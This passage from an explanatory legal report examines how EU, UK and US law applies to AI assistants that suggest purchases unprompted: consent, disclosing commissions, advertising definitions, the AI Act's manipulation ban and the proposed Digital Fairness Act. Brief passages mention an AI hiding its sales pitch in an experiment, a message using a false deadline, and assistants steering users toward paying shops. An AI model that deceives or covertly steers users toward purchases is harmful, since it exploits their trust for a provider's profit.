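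Altogether, the changes cost the provider $7,700. If it also sells subscriptions at $20 a month, it would recover nearly all of that if the better message led 32 of the 1,000 users to stay for an extra year (32 × $240 = $7,680), ignoring the cost of serving them. A provider that earns only commissions couldn't make up the loss this way.

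## What does the law require of an assistant that suggests purchases unasked?

An assistant may legally suggest purchases unasked, but its provider usually has to make clear when a suggestion is advertising. In the EU and the UK, the provider may also need the user's consent before sending it. In the United States, the provider generally doesn't need prior consent as long as people can opt out. Legislators wrote these rules for emails, search pages and social media, so it is often unclear how they apply to an assistant the user chose to install. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would address such assistants directly, but it won't take effect for at least a year.

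### Consent first or opt out later

The closest precedents are the laws on spam. Article 13 of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive lets companies send direct marketing by electronic mail only if the recipient has consented beforehand. The main exception lets a shop that got a customer's address during a sale advertise its own similar products, provided the customer can easily refuse each time. Britain kept nearly the same rule after leaving the EU.

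Under the US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a company may send a commercial email to someone who never asked for it, but it can't use a false sender or a misleading subject line. The company must identify the message as an advertisement, give a postal address, and stop within ten business days if the recipient opts out.

The difference matters most for people who never change a setting. They should get almost no marketing email under the European rule, but could get any amount under the American one.

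### Can a user's own assistant send them spam?

The European definition of electronic mail covers any text, voice, sound or image message that is sent over a public network and can be stored until the recipient collects it. A suggestion stored in an app until the user opens it would arguably fit.

In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the consent rule to an electricity supplier's ads that a free email service had displayed among the messages in its users' inboxes, even though the ads weren't really emails. A list of messages from an assistant is similar, particularly if an offer of costumes looks just like a reminder about the dentist. A feed of ideas that people open to browse is less like an inbox.

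The rule covers only direct marketing, so it wouldn't stop an assistant from telling a user about a $300 refund. An offer to order costumes from a shop that pays the provider looks much more like marketing. EU data protection law requires consent to be specific and informed, so a user who installed a proactive assistant and agreed to "helpful suggestions" may not have agreed to promotions for shops. The exception for existing customers wouldn't cover this offer, since the costumes aren't the provider's own product. A message sent under a standing instruction such as "tell me when costumes go on sale" would be much safer, because the user requested it.

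CAN-SPAM applies to messages sent to an email address. A federal court in California decided in 2011 that this could include messages within Facebook, although the wording seems to exclude messages inside an app. Most of the Act's requirements don't apply to messages that deliver a service the user signed up for, but many messages contain both service and advertising.

An assistant might email a morning summary that lists a dentist's appointment, a rise in the internet bill and an offer of costumes. Under the rules of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, this email is mainly commercial if its subject line suggests an advertisement or if the service information, here the appointment and the bill, doesn't come near the beginning. A provider might therefore avoid most of the CAN-SPAM Act's duties by keeping the offer out of the subject line and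 putting it at the end of the email.

### Making the commercial purpose clear

Even with consent, the provider can't disguise what a message is for. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices toward consumers. A company breaks it by hiding a commercial purpose that isn't apparent from context, if doing so is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

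The directive also lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances, and some of these rules apply differently to unsolicited suggestions than to requested ones. A company must disclose whether anyone paid for a higher ranking in search results, but only when the results respond to a consumer's query, so this rule probably doesn't apply to unsolicited suggestions. The list also bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by email or other remote media, which could apply to an assistant that kept offering costumes after the user had declined. False deadlines are illegal too, so the invented message about FastNet's internet plan would have broken the law by claiming that the offer ended that night.

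In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the national version of this directive in April 2025, with largely the same prohibitions. The Act explicitly covers companies that promote another company's products, as an assistant's provider would.

American law relies on the FTC Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, anyone who recommends a product has to disclose a connection to the seller if people wouldn't expect the connection and it could affect how much weight they give the recommendation. FTC staff wrote in 2023 that people should know if an AI's response steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. But the more common commissions become, the more easily a provider could argue that users expect them. The European exception for a purpose that is apparent from the context has a similar weakness.

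The closest American enforcement cases involve older software. In 2020, the comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC accused it of selling places in rankings it described as objective. In 2022, Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million over messages telling people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards. According to the FTC, lenders turned down almost a third of the people who applied for many of these offers. Credit Karma's messages resembled an assistant's unsolicited suggestions because the company used data it held about each person to choose the offers.

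### Does a commission make a suggestion an advertisement?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label every advertisement, identify who paid for it and explain the main reasons the user is seeing it. But *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act defines advertising narrowly. Whether or not a message is meant to sell something, it counts as advertising only if the platform presented it "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information".

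That wording clearly covers a shop that pays for each view, but a commission is harder to classify:

| What the costume shop pays the provider | Is it payment for promotion? |
|---|---|
| $2 each time the assistant shows the offer | Yes |
| A higher commission than other shops, in return for being suggested first | Probably |
| The same 5% of each sale that every shop pays | Doubtful |

In the last case, the provider could argue that the shop pays for a completed sale, not for the message. A regulator could answer that the provider sends the message to earn that 5%. The 2019 amendments to EU consumer law give some support for the middle row, because under them an increased commission can count as indirect payment for a higher search ranking. But they don't settle how to read the Digital Services Act.

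According to Solarova and colleagues, the definition excludes affiliate content, which earns its creator a commission. On social media, the shop usually pays that commission to an influencer and the platform gets nothing. An assistant's provider would receive the commission itself, so the exclusion may not apply to assistants.

Their audit of TikTok suggests that promotion can still be targeted at minors when the law defines advertising narrowly. They created three pairs of accounts, each with a simulated minor and a simulated adult who had the same interests, and analysed 7,095 videos over ten days. They found no sign that TikTok targeted formal ads at the minors, which the Act prohibits. But promotional videos outside the definition matched the minors' interests, and this targeting was five to eight times stronger than for the formal ads shown to adults. Three pairs of accounts are very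 few, and TikTok may have matched these videos to people's interests as it does with other videos. Still, a provider that had to label sponsored messages but not messages that earn a commission would have a reason to prefer commissions.

The Act may not apply to assistants. Its advertising rules cover online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, whereas an assistant writes privately to one person. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the position as uncertain. The European Commission is still assessing it, and two Italian authorities disagree about it. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive leaves fewer cases uncovered, because it applies to hidden marketing whatever the payment arrangement.

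### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system falls under the main ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
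- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, the AI that had to hide its sales pitch might well meet the first three conditions. But the books were cheap, so choosing the wrong one caused no significant harm. Most ordinary selling falls outside the ban for the same reason. The Act's introduction also states that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

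The harm can be financial, and a company doesn't need to have intended it. How to treat many small losses is less clear. The household that pays an extra $104 a year for detergent loses little, but a million such households would lose $104 million. Because the Act also refers to harm to groups, a regulator could argue that the total is significant. A company would presumably answer that a trivial loss doesn't become serious because many people suffer it.

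A separate ban covers AI that exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, which is easier to imagine from debt than from buying a costume. An assistant that noticed a user's overdraft and pressed them to take out a payday loan would be much closer to breaking the law than one that suggested a costume.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

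The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. The Act would move the substance of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). This would let the Commission enforce the rules itself in some large cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

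Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for consumers. When people first use such software, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none, and they could change that choice at any time. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, says an assistant would be covered even if its user approves every purchase. The rules would therefore probably cover products such as Muse and dots, but perhaps not a chatbot that can only link to a shop.

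The most important clause for unsolicited suggestions would require the assistant to disclose any payment the provider receives for proposing a contract, or any conflict of interest involving the merchant, and to get the user's confirmation. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, notes that this would apply even if the user had chosen to confirm nothing. The clause would largely avoid the dispute over whether a commission counts as payment for promotion, because a provider that earns 5% of a sale has a conflict of interest either way.

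Suppose a household lets its assistant spend $200 a month on groceries. If the provider earns money only from subscriptions, the assistant could order detergent without asking. If the provider earns commissions, the assistant would have to ask before each order that pays one. Providers would then have a good reason to give up commissions on routine purchases, because constant questions would make their assistants much less convenient. But some might keep the commissions and count on users to approve every order without reading it.

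The clause would change less for a costume offer. Muse and dots already ask before buying, so the clause would add only the disclosure, which would come with the proposed contract, after the assistant has brought up Halloween. The assistant wouldn't have to show a cheaper shop. Article 26 also excludes financial services.

The proposal's broader ban on deceptive design would limit how an assistant could word its suggestions. Dolejš reports that the forbidden practices would include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, which seems to cover a button labelled "No, I'll keep overpaying". The ban on targeted advertising is narrower than the one in the Commission's preferred option. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, that option included a ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but the proposed article covers only minors and sensitive data, such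 as health information.

Experts disagree about whether the proposal goes far enough. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück University, thinks it closes gaps that the Digital Services Act and AI Act left open on shopping agents (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Digitalregeln*). The Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work, so this isn't a detached view. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well enough from problems with AI agents. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it still leaves too much of the work to users. That criticism fits Article 26 quite well, because the article relies on people choosing a setting and reading a disclosure.

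The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and *Digitalregeln* cites a timetable under which they would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

### Britain and the United States in late 2026

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has relied on existing law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) offers guidance to businesses that use agents for tasks such as recommending products. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, reports that a business is responsible for what its agent does even if another company designed or supplied it. A costume shop therefore couldn't blame the maker of its AI for a false discount. The guidance also advises businesses to consider labelling an agent if customers might mistake it for a person, though such a label doesn't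 show who profits from a suggestion.

The CMA has also warned about agents that use manipulative design to increase sales, and about people letting agents make purchases that they can no longer easily check. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* notes that the CMA can impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover under the 2024 Act, whether a human or an AI broke the rules. The CMA no longer has to go to court before imposing a fine.

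In the United States, Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies in January 2026 with questions about advertising in chatbots, but his letter created no legal duty. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026), a Senate bill called the AI Agent Act would require large platforms to let in outside agents and require the platforms' own agents to be loyal to users. If that duty of loyalty covered unsolicited suggestions, it could forbid an assistant from choosing a worse costume because it pays more, rather than only requiring the assistant to disclose the payment.

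American courts have begun to decide whom an AI agent acts for. In August 2026, a federal appeals court set aside a preliminary order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. According to Legal 500, the court held that under a federal computer-crime law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's site. The ruling doesn't concern advertising, and its reasoning doesn't apply well to unsolicited suggestions, because a user hasn't directed the agent to do anything until they accept a suggestion.

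### An offer to order costumes

Suppose an assistant writes to a parent who never asked about costumes: "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" If the parent says yes, the assistant proposes two for $60 from a shop that pays the assistant's provider 5% of the sale, or $3.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before the message | Probably required | Probably required | Not required |
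| Commercial purpose | Must be clear | Must be clear | Must be clear |
| Commission | Disclosure probably required | Disclosure probably required | Disclosure required if it matters to users and they wouldn't expect it |
| Ban on manipulative AI | Exists, but the harm is too small | No equivalent | No federal equivalent |
| Returning the costumes | Usually possible within 14 days | Usually possible within 14 days | Depends mostly on the shop |

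If the provider mentions the commission only when the parent sees the finished order, that could be too late. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2013 that the law protects both the decision to buy and decisions closely connected to it, such as whether to enter a shop. Saying yes to the assistant is arguably a similar decision. The FTC also regards a misleading first contact as deceptive even if the company tells the truth before the sale.

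A safer message would be: "Halloween is coming up. A shop that pays us a commission has costumes from $25. Do you want to see them, or should I stop suggesting costumes?" This would probably be legal in the United States, and also in the EU and the UK if the parent had agreed to receive promotions. The assistant generally wouldn't have to mention that another shop sells the same costumes for $20, as long as it didn't claim to have found the best price.
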